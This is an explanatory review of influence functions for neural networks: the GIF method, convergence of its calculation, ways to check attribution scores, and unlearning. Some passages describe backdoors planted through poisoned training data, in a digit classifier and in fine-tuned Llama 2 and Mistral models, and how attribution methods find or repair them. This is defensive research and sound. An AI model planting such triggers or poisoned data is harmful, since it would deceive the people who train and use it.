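In the 2024 version of their paper, Lyu and colleagues describe the freezing update as misdirected because it discards information. This criticism is hard to defend for a quadratic loss, where freezing finds the best setting the free parameters can reach. They are more careful in a later revision, which covers research up to 2025. There they explain that the two methods solve different problems, and that an exact solution of the freezing problem has the lowest loss of any update to the same parameters,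 including GIF's.

The revision also gives a reason to care about the leftover gradient. If the loss curves upwards in every direction near the solution, the distance between the updated and retrained parameters is at most the length of the leftover gradient divided by the smallest curvature. In the example the smallest curvature is 0.38, so this limit is 1.17 for GIF, 1.31 for freezing and 3.70 for projecting. Yet GIF's actual distance is the largest of the three, so a smaller leftover gradient lowers the limit but doesn't guarantee a smaller distance.

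### Choosing which parameters may change

Trying every possible set J is infeasible, since there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 parameters from 1,000. Lyu and colleagues instead use two rules borrowed from network pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting its least important connections. The highest-outputs rule runs the target data through the network and selects the parameters associated with the largest outputs in each layer. The highest-gradients rule selects those with the largest gradients in the backward pass. Both rules select the same percentage of parameters from every layer, and they do so during an ordinary pass through the network, which adds little computation.

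Both rules rest on the plausible assumption that a parameter matters to an example if it is very active on that example. But a parameter that is very active on one class of images may be just as active on the others, and neither rule accounts for this. Neither rule uses the Hessian, which determines how stable the least-squares solution will be.

The first version of the paper compared the rules on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The researchers removed the digit 8 and measured the loss on the other digits, which should stay low, and on the 8s, which should rise. With 5% of the parameters free, the loss on the other digits was 0.05 for highest outputs, 0.04 for highest gradients and 0.08 for a random selection. The loss on the 8s was about 6.2 for both rules and 4.4 for the random selection. With 50% free, the loss on the other digits rose to 0.69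 for highest outputs, 0.81 for highest gradients and 1.46 for the random selection.

The later revision introduces a rule called CAPS, which scores whole blocks of parameters. For a block B with target gradient g_B and approximate curvature C_B, the score is

g_Bᵀ (C_B + λI)⁻¹ g_B

This estimates how much of the gradient the block could cancel if only that block changed. Dividing by the curvature favours flat blocks, but the solution is also unstable in those blocks, so CAPS discards numerically unstable blocks before ranking the rest.

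An error bound in the same revision shows the trade-off behind any such choice. One term grows with the size of the update, because the Hessian changes as the parameters move, and the other is the gradient that the update leaves uncancelled. Leaving out flat directions can make the update smaller, but every parameter left out may add to the uncancelled gradient. The bound assumes a loss that curves upwards everywhere near the solution, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

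### Why the calculation converges

LiSSA, the repeated sum that Koh and Liang used, converges only if the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure the loss's curvature in different directions, all lie between 0 and 2. If one eigenvalue is −0.5, each round multiplies the previous term in that direction by 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, so the terms keep growing. Dividing the loss by 10 reduces the factor to 1.05, which only slows the growth. Damping, which adds λ to every eigenvalue, works only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue, which nobody knows in advance.

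GIF's formula inverts H_JᵀH_J, and its modified LiSSA repeats the step

xₖ = H_Jᵀg + (I − H_JᵀH_J) xₖ₋₁

The eigenvalues of H_JᵀH_J are squares, so none of them can be negative. A curvature of −0.5 becomes 0.25, and the factor becomes 0.75, which is below 1. The only remaining problem is an eigenvalue that is too large, and rescaling does fix that. Dividing the loss by M divides both H_J and g by M. H_JᵀH_J and H_Jᵀg are then both divided by M², so the eigenvalues shrink but the solution stays the same. The algorithm runs the series and, if it diverges, divides the loss by a constant and starts again. The later revision's proof adds the condition that the columns of H_J are independent.

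Squaring the eigenvalues provides this stability but slows convergence, because it also squares the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If the curvatures range from 0.01 to 1, ordinary LiSSA needs about 460 rounds to reduce the error in the flattest direction to a hundredth of its starting value. With the squared matrix, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0001 and the same reduction takes about 46,000 rounds. Each round also needs two Hessian-vector products instead of one. A good choice of J can offset some of this extra computation by avoiding the flattest directions.

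LiSSA's random batches also bias estimates of squared curvature, because the average of a squared estimate is not the square of the average. If a curvature of 1 is estimated as 0 in half the batches and 2 in the other half, the average square is 2 instead of 1. The later revision fixes this by drawing two independent batches per round and multiplying their estimates, which gives the right average.

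Squaring the Hessian lets GIF converge despite negative curvature, but the resulting shift can still increase the loss. Suppose a single parameter has curvature −0.5 and an example's gradient is 1. Extra weight on that example should push the parameter down, because that lowers the example's loss. GIF instead returns a shift of +2, where the gradient of the new objective is zero but the objective is at a maximum.

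### Removing a class of images

In the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues removed one class from VGG-11, an image classifier trained on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and compared the edited network with one retrained without that class. If the removal works, accuracy on the removed class should fall to zero, and test accuracy on the remaining classes should stay close to the retrained network's.

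According to the 2024 version, updating 5% of the parameters with GIF gave a test accuracy of 90.13%. The standard influence function, which updates all the parameters, gave 86.06%, and retraining gave 91.79%. GIF therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the standard method and retraining.

However, freezing reached 89.24%, and its error bars overlap with GIF's. So most of the improvement over the standard method comes from updating fewer parameters, which freezing also does, and there is only weak evidence that least squares adds anything at this setting.

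The first version compares the restricted methods more fully, using the highest-outputs rule and removing all pictures of ships. The retrained network scored 91.34% on the other classes.

| Share of parameters updated | Test accuracy, GIF | Test accuracy, freezing | Test accuracy, projecting | Accuracy on ships, GIF | Accuracy on ships, freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.40% | 85.16% | 63.53% | 0.43% | 1.73% |
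| 30% | 83.59% | 77.42% | 66.21% | 3.10% | 5.95% |
| 50% | 76.62% | 70.99% | 62.76% | 5.03% | 7.23% |

Projecting does badly throughout, as the two-parameter example would suggest. GIF clearly beats freezing when 30% or 50% of the parameters are free, but both methods do best at 10%, where GIF leads by only about one percentage point. The choice between them therefore matters least for someone who follows the paper's advice to update few parameters.

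The loss on the removed data is a closer check on whether the edited network resembles the retrained one, and GIF does worse on it. In the 2024 version, the network edited by GIF had a cross-entropy loss of 5.31, against 8.66 for the retrained network, and the standard influence function came closer to the retrained value. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.5% and 0.02% for the correct answer, so both networks rarely choose the removed class, but the edited one gives it nearly 30 times as much probability.

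The way the researchers chose the size of the update also limits what the experiment can show. In principle, the theory fixes the size, since removing data corresponds to a known value of ε. They found that this value underestimates the change that a network needs, as Koh and colleagues had found for groups in simpler models. They therefore kept only the direction of the GIF update. They scaled it to length one, moved the parameters along it in steps of 0.03, and stopped at the best F₁ score:

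F₁ = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the test accuracy and b is one minus the accuracy on the removed class. The experiment reports these same quantities, so its results show how good the best point along each direction is, not how well GIF predicts the size of a change. A developer with data to measure both accuracies can search for a stopping point in the same way. This search isn't available to correct an influence estimate used to forecast the effect of removing data.

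### Repairing a backdoored network

A network can appear to forget a class for a trivial reason. Lowering one number, the bias of the "ship" output, stops the network from ever answering "ship" but leaves its other knowledge intact. The researchers raise this problem, and they designed a second experiment in which changing one output would not be enough to succeed.

To test the generalised influence function (GIF), researchers added a faint chequered pattern to 30% of the MNIST training images and changed the labels of those images to 4. A small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, trained on this data, classified ordinary digits correctly but classified any digit with the pattern as a 4. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data. GIF then estimated the effect of replacing the false labels with the true ones by subtracting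 the influence of the mislabelled images and adding the influence of the same images with correct labels.

| Network | Patterned images called 4 | Patterned images read correctly | Ordinary test images read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100.00% | 9.50% | 98.96% |
| GIF, 10% of parameters | 9.52% | 98.63% | 98.46% |
| GIF, 30% of parameters | 9.64% | 97.49% | 98.33% |
| GIF, 50% of parameters | 9.72% | 91.57% | 86.48% |
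| Retrained with true labels | 9.46% | 99.76% | 98.98% |

About one image in ten is a 4, so a repaired network should have a value of 9.5% in the first column. Updating a tenth of the parameters removed the backdoor almost completely and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by half a percentage point. This result is better evidence than class removal, because the network had to recover the right answer for each patterned image instead of just avoiding one answer. Lowering the bias for the digit 4 would have caused errors on genuine 4s.

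The table has no results for freezing or for the standard influence function. The 2024 version does compare GIF with other influence functions on changing labels, and reports that GIF was the most accurate with 5% of the parameters updated. To use the procedure, a defender must also already know which images carry the pattern and what their true labels are. A defender with that information could train the network a little longer on the corrected images, so the natural baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of computation.

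### Later tests

The later revision repeats class removal on five datasets, two of them text, and averages its results over 20 random seeds. In the table, "gradient captured" is the length of the part of the target gradient that the free parameters can cancel, divided by the length of the full target gradient.

| Dataset | Network | Retrained accuracy | GIF accuracy | Gradient captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
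| MNIST (digits) | Eight-layer fully connected | 98.09% | 94.95% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-18 | 85.86% | 85.87% | 95% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG-11 | 95.51% | 95.14% | 85% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | Two-layer BERT | 65.52% | 65.45% | 99% |
| PubMed RCT-20k (medical abstracts) | Two-layer BERT | 87.64% | 87.20% | 99% |

On every dataset except MNIST, GIF's accuracy on the remaining classes is within half a percentage point of retraining's. The dataset with the worst result also has the least captured gradient, which fits the theory, though five datasets can't establish the link. The CIFAR-10 network scored 86.09% on all ten classes before editing, so an accuracy of 85.87% on the nine remaining classes mainly shows that the edit did little damage. It is little evidence of whether the edited and retrained networks make the same predictions. The editing procedure still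 uses only the direction of the update and searches for the best stopping point.

On MNIST, accuracy depended heavily on how the parameters to update were selected. With 10% of the parameters updated, accuracy on the remaining digits was 94.97% when selecting the highest outputs, 94.85% for the highest gradients and 94.95% for CAPS, so the new rule brought no improvement. The standard influence function, which updates all the parameters, reached 93.38%. Selecting 10% at random gave 87.85% and selecting the lowest outputs gave 57.18%, so updating fewer parameters helped only when they were selected well.

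The researchers also calculated the error bound for each selection. Without a factor common to all the selections, the bound is 1.095 for the standard method and 1.085 for GIF with CAPS, a difference of less than 1%. It is higher for a random selection (1.214) than for the lowest outputs (1.155), although the random selection was far more accurate. The bound separates good selections from bad ones here but doesn't rank the bad ones correctly. Lyu and colleagues describe the calculation as a consistency check that doesn't verify the bound's assumptions.

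The researchers showed pictures from the removed CIFAR-10 class to versions of VGG-11 with 5%, 15% or 30% of the parameters updated, and recorded which of the other labels each version chose. The pattern of labels resembled that of a retrained network. They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most affect a prediction. On removed images, the highlighted regions were similar to those of the retrained network, while on the remaining images they were closer to those of the original. These comparisons, made by inspecting charts and heat maps, suggest that the edit does more than suppress one output, but proving that a network has lost all trace of the removed data takes stricter tests.

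GIF's own developers ran all of these tests, and used only small networks. Independent research supports part of the conjecture behind the method. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui et al. (2026) found that removing data with Newton steps is highly sensitive to degenerate Hessians, those with nearly flat directions, including in large language models. Their remedy lets all the parameters change but adds a penalty that grows with the cube of the update's length, which discourages very large changes. They report that a version of it works at the scale of language models. Their findings confirm that flat directions can spoil a full update, but don't show that choosing parameters by their activity is the best way to avoid those directions.

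### Which of the three uses the experiments tested

Class removal and backdoor repair are both forms of model optimisation, since each changes the parameters of a trained network. The evidence for this use is limited to correcting the effect of data that the developer has already identified, in a small classifier, with accuracy measurements to guide the size of the edit. Under those conditions GIF works well, and usually better than updating the whole network.

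The experiments don't test dataset curation. None of them uses GIF scores to find bad examples or choose a training set. The backdoor experiment involves relabelling, but the researchers already knew which labels were faulty because they had created them. The paper lists data scoring among the established uses of influence functions, but this refers to earlier methods.

Extending GIF to that use would also raise a practical problem, because the selection rules choose the free parameters according to the target data, so each training example could have its own set J. The scores would then come from different restricted problems and might not be comparable. Researchers would also lose the usual shortcut of solving once for the query and reusing the result for every training example. Choosing one set J for each query would restore the shortcut, but the experiments did not test that method.

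The claim about interpretability has even less support. Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image a network relies on, not which training examples led it to do so. A test of interpretability would use GIF to rank the training examples behind a particular prediction, then check the ranking by retraining without the top examples. The paper's results concern model editing and don't establish its claim about data analysis and interpretability.

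## How can an influence estimate be checked?

An influence estimate is a prediction about a model that nobody has trained, so the most direct check is to train that model and compare. For a large model this usually takes too much compute, so many researchers rely on weaker evidence. From weakest to strongest, the usual tests are reading the top-scoring examples, recovering planted examples, comparing scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining, comparing them with the results of retraining on many random subsets, and changing the data according to the scores before training again.

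### Reading the top examples

The easiest test is to look at the highest-scoring examples and judge whether they seem relevant. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on some harmful examples, and it produced instructions for insider trading. Two influence methods ranked an explanation of linear regression as the most influential training example for this output. Feature similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, instead picked out instructions for identity theft.

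Reading the training examples that an estimate ranks as most influential can expose gross errors and suggest hypotheses, but it can't show that removing an example would change the output. Examples that look similar to the output may well be influential, though a text search could find them without using any information about training. An odd-looking example can also have a real effect, for instance by teaching the model a style of answer.

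The list may also depend on chance in the calculation. LiSSA estimates the Hessian from a random sample of the training data, and Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, found that small samples gave inconsistent results when they removed a class from an image classifier. Random sampling needed 1,300 images to reach its best result, while a sampler guided by the model's predictions needed 900 to match it. Repeating the calculation with a new random sample is therefore a sensible first step, though a stable list can still be wrong.

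Another preliminary check compares a fast estimate with a calculation of the same quantity that takes more compute. Grosse and colleagues, for example, checked their estimates against iterative methods. Agreement confirms the arithmetic but is no evidence that the estimate predicts the effect of retraining.

### Recovering planted examples

In a planting test, a researcher adds examples with a known and distinctive effect to the training data, trains the model, and checks whether those examples receive the highest influence scores for queries that show the effect. The researcher already knows which examples should score highest, so checking the scores doesn't require retraining the model.

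Li and colleagues ran three such tests on Llama 2 and Mistral, two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. In the first, they mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for a harmful output from Llama 2 was one of the 20. DataInf is a fast approximation of the influence function for models that, like these two, were fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters.

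| Harmful and harmless examples | Random guess | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 60 | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 230 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, two of the gradient-based methods did far worse than guessing. A few harmless examples with unusually large gradients may have dominated every list. The other two tests gave similar results, except that every method did well on a set of arithmetic problems. When the researchers planted one backdoor trigger, DataInf matched 73% of Llama 2's outputs to an example with the right trigger, but only 26% when they planted five different triggers. Feature similarity matched all of the outputs in both cases.

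Even feature similarity found fewer of the harmful examples than these figures suggest. When the data had 230 harmless examples, the 20 examples ranked highest by feature similarity included about half of the harmful ones for Llama 2 and only 16% for Mistral.

Two of the three explanations that Li and colleagues offer for the poor results concern damping and fine-tuning. They argue that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, which turns the influence function into a gradient dot product. The similar results in the LiSSA and dot-product columns support this. However, their mathematical argument requires damping to be large compared with the curvature in the directions that matter, even if many other directions are flat. They also suggest that fine-tuning may not reach a clear minimum, which makes the gradients unreliable.

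The third and most general explanation is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data both moved Llama 2's parameters by 0.13, yet only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because they multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient and so can predict very different effects for two changes of equal length. The study is good evidence against these particular approximations on small fine-tuning sets, but much weaker evidence against influence functions in general.

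Planting tests also assume that the planted examples are the most influential. As a group they clearly mattered here, since harmful requests succeeded 90.5% of the time after fine-tuning on the mixed dataset and 0.5% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. But these rates don't show which of the 20 planted examples mattered for a given query, or whether some harmless example mattered too. Planted examples also tend to look different from the rest of the data, which makes them easy to find by similarity. Planted label errors, a common variant, are an even less direct test, because researchers usually search for them using each example's influence on itself rather than on a query.

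### Leave-one-out retraining and seed noise

Researchers can check influence scores against leave-one-out retraining, which requires no assumptions about which examples should matter. They remove one example at a time, retrain the model, and correlate the actual changes in the query loss with the predicted ones. This is an excellent test of a single-example estimate for a model whose training loss has a single minimum, but in a neural network, the effect of one example is often smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data.

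Suppose that removing an example raises the query loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher would need about 20,000 training runs with the example and 20,000 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. If the researcher instead removes 100 such examples and their effects add up to 0.1, two runs with them and two without are enough, because the effect is 100 times larger relative to the seed noise.

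In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the problem on small image classifiers. They treated the trained model as a random draw from a distribution instead of a fixed result of the data. For each training example, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 consisted of five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

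With random initialisation, the mean p-value was 0.33 for a network trained on 150 images of three digits and 0.69 for one trained on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of an effect. When the researchers fixed the initial parameters and varied only the order of the data, the mean p-value for the digit network fell to 0.025, but adding one layer to that network raised it to 0.37. As written, the calculation treats all 2,500 pairings of the models as independent although there are only 100 models, so it probably understates the noise.

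In the digit experiment with random initialisation, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. The cosine between two gradients (their dot product after scaling both to length one) was very stable across runs, with a mean p-value of 0.003, but the leave-one-out effect it was supposed to predict was not. A consistent score therefore does not prove that the effect is consistent. Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs of training and test images with reliable effects, and recommended using influence estimates only for such pairs.

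Hong and colleagues report that Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) traced much of the error in leave-one-out tests to randomness in initialisation and training, so the tests themselves caused some of the estimates' apparent failures. Researchers can therefore test estimates either against a single run with a fixed seed, as with MAGIC, or against an average over many seeds. A method that passes one test may fail the other, because rankings from different seeds can be almost unrelated.

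### The linear datamodelling score

The linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, reduces the noise problem by changing much of the dataset at once. It measures how well influence scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, S₁ to Sₘ, each containing a fixed share of it, such as half.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record its average output f(Sⱼ) on the query.
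3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. Call this sum g(Sⱼ).
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average the result over many queries.

For example, suppose three training examples, A, B and C, have estimated influences of 3, 1 and −2, where a positive number means that including the example raises the output. The researcher trains a model on each pair.

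| Training pair | Predicted output | Predicted rank | Actual output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |

If d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

Seed noise can still affect the result. If another seed gave an output of 2.6 for A and B, the score would rise to 1 without any change in the estimates. Real tests therefore use many more subsets. Deng and colleagues report that tens to hundreds of models are usually enough, whatever the size of the dataset, but training even that many takes too much computation for most large language models.

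The LDS also misses errors of scale, because it depends only on ranks. Multiplying all three influences by ten would give predictions of 40, 10 and −10 but the same LDS. Adding up influences assumes that examples don't interact, so a low LDS may reflect interactions between them instead of bad individual estimates.

An estimator can have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the most influential example. Suppose 5,000 examples each have an influence of 0.01, another 5,000 each have an influence of −0.01, and one has an influence of 0.5. If an estimator scores the first 10,000 correctly but gives the last one a zero, its predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.9 with the true outputs on random halves of the data, because the 10,000 small effects account for four fifths of the variation in those outputs.

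### Do better Hessians give better scores?

Because the LDS compares estimates with actual retraining, researchers can use it to find out which approximations make the estimates less accurate. Hong and colleagues tested approximations of the Hessian this way, using networks trained on 1,617 small images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they trained 5,000 networks, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data. Averaging over 50 seeds makes this one of the more careful tests of its kind.

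The exact Hessian generally gave the best scores, closely followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix. Ignoring interactions between layers lowered the LDS, EK-FAC usually lowered it further, and K-FAC scored lowest. The table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total loss of accuracy in an eight-layer network. "Hessian error" measures how far the approximate inverse is from inverting the true Hessian.

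| Approximation added | Share of Hessian error and of LDS loss, 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix | 4% and 72% | 3% and 19% | 0% and 5% |
| No interactions between layers | 7% and 13% | 13% and 26% | 8% and 47% |
| EK-FAC | 30% and −2% | 27% and 30% | 51% and 9% |
| K-FAC | 60% and 18% | 58% and 24% | 41% and 39% |

The step that distorts the Hessian most is often not the one that damages the influence scores most. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the Hessian error but 72% of the loss in LDS, so someone who compared only the matrices would have chosen the wrong approximation to improve. In the paper's abstract, the researchers attribute most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's final step, but that step accounted for at most 46% of the LDS loss in any setting.

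These results justify work on better approximations, at least for small networks. They may not apply to the usual practice with large models, because the researchers discarded the directions with almost no curvature instead of using damping. The differences between methods also narrowed as training approached convergence.

### Changing the data and retraining

The strongest test is to use the scores to choose a change to the data, then retrain the model on the changed data. If the scores are right, removing the examples that most support a behaviour should weaken it, and removing those that most oppose it should strengthen it. Unlike the LDS, this tests the top-ranked examples, which are the ones people act on.

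The result means little without controls, because removing any tenth of a dataset may change a model. A researcher should therefore also remove random groups of the same size. Removing groups chosen by BM25 or feature similarity is a harder test of whether the influence calculation adds anything to a search that takes less compute. The researcher should train with several seeds for each group, for the reasons above.

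A related measure, brittleness, is the smallest number of training examples whose removal would change a model's prediction. Researchers use influence scores to search for such a set. If removing 20 high-scoring examples changes a prediction, the brittleness is at most 20. A smaller set might also work, because the search usually ranks examples one by one and ignores interactions between them.

Many tests on language models replace full retraining with something shorter, such as continuing training from a saved checkpoint or fine-tuning on the selected data. Deng and colleagues warn that gains from light fine-tuning may not appear in full training. An even shorter test, called tail-patch, takes one more training step on a high-scoring example and measures the change in the probability of the query's answer. Because the model has probably already seen that example, tail-patch is a fair test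 of a one-step estimate but a poor test of what would happen without the example. Researchers who can train from scratch can also divide the corpus into controlled splits in advance.

### What happened when DATE-LM tested practical uses

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark around the jobs that influence estimates are supposed to do. They chose this approach partly because even an approximate retraining test such as the LDS takes hundreds of training runs. It has three tasks:

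- **Selecting training data.** A method chooses web pages for a model with a billion parameters, which then trains on them for 200 steps and takes seven standard tests. In a second version, the method chooses examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a particular task.
- **Finding unsafe data.** Fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals to harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style.
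- **Tracing facts.** The method looks for the training examples behind a fact that the model has learned. The researchers replaced some names in those examples with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would not be enough.

The table shows part of the results. The first column gives average test accuracy for the later of two starting checkpoints. The other columns are for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The two columns on unsafe data give a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, and the last column gives the share of relevant examples in the top 50. LESS is a gradient-based method designed for language models.

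| Method | Selecting web pages | Unsafe data | Unsafe data with refusals | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.8% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 50.3% | – | – | 0.24 |
| Feature similarity | 50.2% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient dot product | – | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Gradient cosine | 50.3% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LESS | – | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| EK-FAC | – | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Best classifier built for the task | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.82 | – |

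For selecting web pages, a simple classifier of educational value did best and added only 7% to the computation, whereas the gradient cosine took 11 times as much computation as random choice. All the differences in score were below one percentage point. In the fine-tuning version, three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on the same test, so small gaps may well be due to chance. A method could also do worse than random choice if the researchers added too much or too little randomness to its selections. The table uses the best setting for each method.

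The refusals made all the gradient and feature methods in the table much worse at finding unsafe data, but barely affected the best classifier. With the 8-billion-parameter model, feature similarity's score fell from 0.99 to 0.59. This helps to explain why feature similarity succeeded in the planting tests by Li and colleagues, where the harmless examples didn't look like the harmful ones.

Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues conclude that these methods consistently beat the baselines, but the lead is small and depends on which gradient method is used. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient cosine found 62.6% of the relevant examples, feature similarity found 62.5%, and the gradient dot product found only 22.6%.

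The last two tasks still test recovery of known examples, so the researchers also retrained models to test for actual influence. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made a model safer, and removing the examples that attribution methods had traced changed the model's factual answers more than other removals did. These retraining results are stronger evidence than the recovery scores because they show that the selected data affected the model.

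### Why a good result does not carry over to another use

No method performed best on every task in DATE-LM, as one would expect if the tasks depend on different properties of the scores. For example, feature similarity finds harmful text because harmful texts resemble one another, but it ignores labels, so it can't predict the effect of correcting a label. A high LDS shows that a method ranks random subsets well on average, but explaining a single output requires the top few examples to be right.

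The safest test is therefore a small version of the intended use.

| Intended use | What the scores must get right | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the worst tenth of a dataset | The combined effect of the lowest-scoring examples | Retrain without them, and without a random tenth |
| Edit a model's parameters | The direction and size of the change | Compare the edited and retrained models on many inputs |
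| Explain one output | The few examples that matter most for that output | Remove them and retrain with several seeds |
| Pay the owners of training data | The size of each owner's contribution | Retrain without each owner's data |

A change of model, dataset or training length can also invalidate an earlier test. In the same small network, the ranking of Hessian approximations by how much accuracy they lose changed between 10 and 1,000 epochs of training. MAGIC's predictions were near-perfect on short runs but no better than chance on a long one.

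### Checking scores that someone else computed

When influence scores are used to pay data owners, the company that calculates the scores may gain by reporting false ones, and the owners lack the resources to repeat the calculation. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, propose an interactive proof, in which a party with little computing power (the verifier) questions a powerful one that it doesn't trust (the prover).

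The obvious check is to retrain the model on a few random subsets of the data and measure how well the scores predict the outputs. The number of runs needed depends on the required accuracy, not the size of the dataset. But a company could pass this check with scores that are much worse than the ones it could have reported. Suppose a company's scores have a mean squared error of 0.22 and the verifier accepts anything below 0.25. The verifier can't tell whether 0.22 is the best possible error or whether honest scores would have had an error of 0.022. If the company pays for data in proportion to the scores, it could halve every score, and therefore its payments, and still pass.

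The verifier therefore needs to know the lowest error that any set of additive scores could reach. An existing algorithm can estimate this without finding the best scores, by comparing models trained on pairs of overlapping subsets. If the memberships of two subsets have a correlation of ρ, the average product of the two outputs is

B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

B₁ is the variation that additive scores can explain, and the terms from B₂ onwards come from interactions between examples. Measuring the product at a few values of ρ gives B₀ and B₁, and subtracting them from the total leaves the unavoidable error. The full procedure has four steps:

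1. The verifier sends the prover a list of random subsets and seeds, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset and returns the models together with its influence scores.
3. The verifier repeats the marked training runs and stops if any of the models differ.
4. If they match, the verifier uses the returned models to estimate both the error of the scores and the lowest possible error. It accepts the scores if the two are within a tolerance ε.

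A prover that falsifies many models will probably fail the spot checks, and Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few false models can't distort the estimate by much. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The number of training runs the verifier does itself grows in proportion to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ if it did them all. For ε = 0.1, these factors are 100 and 1,000.

The guarantee is only that the scores are close to the best additive ones. If examples interact strongly, even the best additive scores may predict poorly. The guarantee also assumes a fixed seed for each training run, so it doesn't ensure that the scores would hold for other seeds. The spot checks work only if repeating a run gives an equivalent model.

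The tolerance also applies to all the scores together. When each example has an even chance of being in a subset, the gap in mean squared error equals the sum of the squared errors in the scores. If 10,000 owners each have a true score of 0.001, setting every score to zero creates a gap of 0.01, which a tolerance of ε = 0.01 allows. Detecting this error would require a smaller ε, and therefore more training runs, as the number of owners grows.

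## Can influence estimates remove or repair what a trained model has learned?

A developer may need to remove data from a trained model because a person has asked for deletion, the data infringes copyright, or an attacker has poisoned it. Retraining without the unwanted examples, known as the forget set, is the surest method, but each request requires a full training run. Machine unlearning aims for the same result with less computation.

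Influence estimates are a natural tool for unlearning because they predict how a model would change if it were retrained without the unwanted data. A developer can apply the predicted change directly to the parameters, or predict the retrained model's outputs and fine-tune the existing model to match them. For neural networks, the evidence is stronger for matching outputs.

### Editing the parameters directly

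A direct edit has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each example in the forget set, and add up the gradients.
2. Multiply the sum by the inverse Hessian.
3. Move the parameters by the result, scaled by a step size α.
4. Test the model, then stop or repeat from the new parameters.

With n training examples in total, the update is

θ₁ = θ₀ + (α/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ₀)

where the sum runs over the forget set. To repair mislabelled examples instead of removing them, the developer subtracts the gradients of the corrected versions from the sum, as in the generalised influence function's backdoor repair.

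In theory α should be 1, but that step is usually too short, so developers often increase α. This lengthens the whole update without changing its direction. Rescaled influence functions give each example its own factor, 1/(1 − h), so they can correct the direction too. The direction changes little when all the examples have similar leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this is why ordinary influence functions often rank groups correctly while underestimating their effects. In a task using images of cats and dogs, the factors differed so much between groups that the ordinary estimates also ranked the groups incorrectly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

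The size of the forget set limits both versions. For a linear regression with n random examples and d parameters, Rubinstein and Hopkins show that the rescaled estimate stays close to a Newton step if the group is much smaller than n/√d, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers groups of up to about n/d². With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, the limit is 10,000 examples for the rescaled estimate and 0.01, less than a single example, for the ordinary one. Ordinary estimates may still work beyond the guaranteed range. The experiments on rescaling used only logistic regression, so they don't show that it works for editing a deep network.

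Repeating the edit can make the result worse. For the model that fits a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the correct answer after removing the 10 is 2. The edit can be repeated by subtracting the 10's influence again, recalculated at the new parameters, or by following the gradient of the three remaining numbers. The table uses the original curvature throughout.

| Round | Subtracting the 10's influence again | Following the remaining data |
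|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
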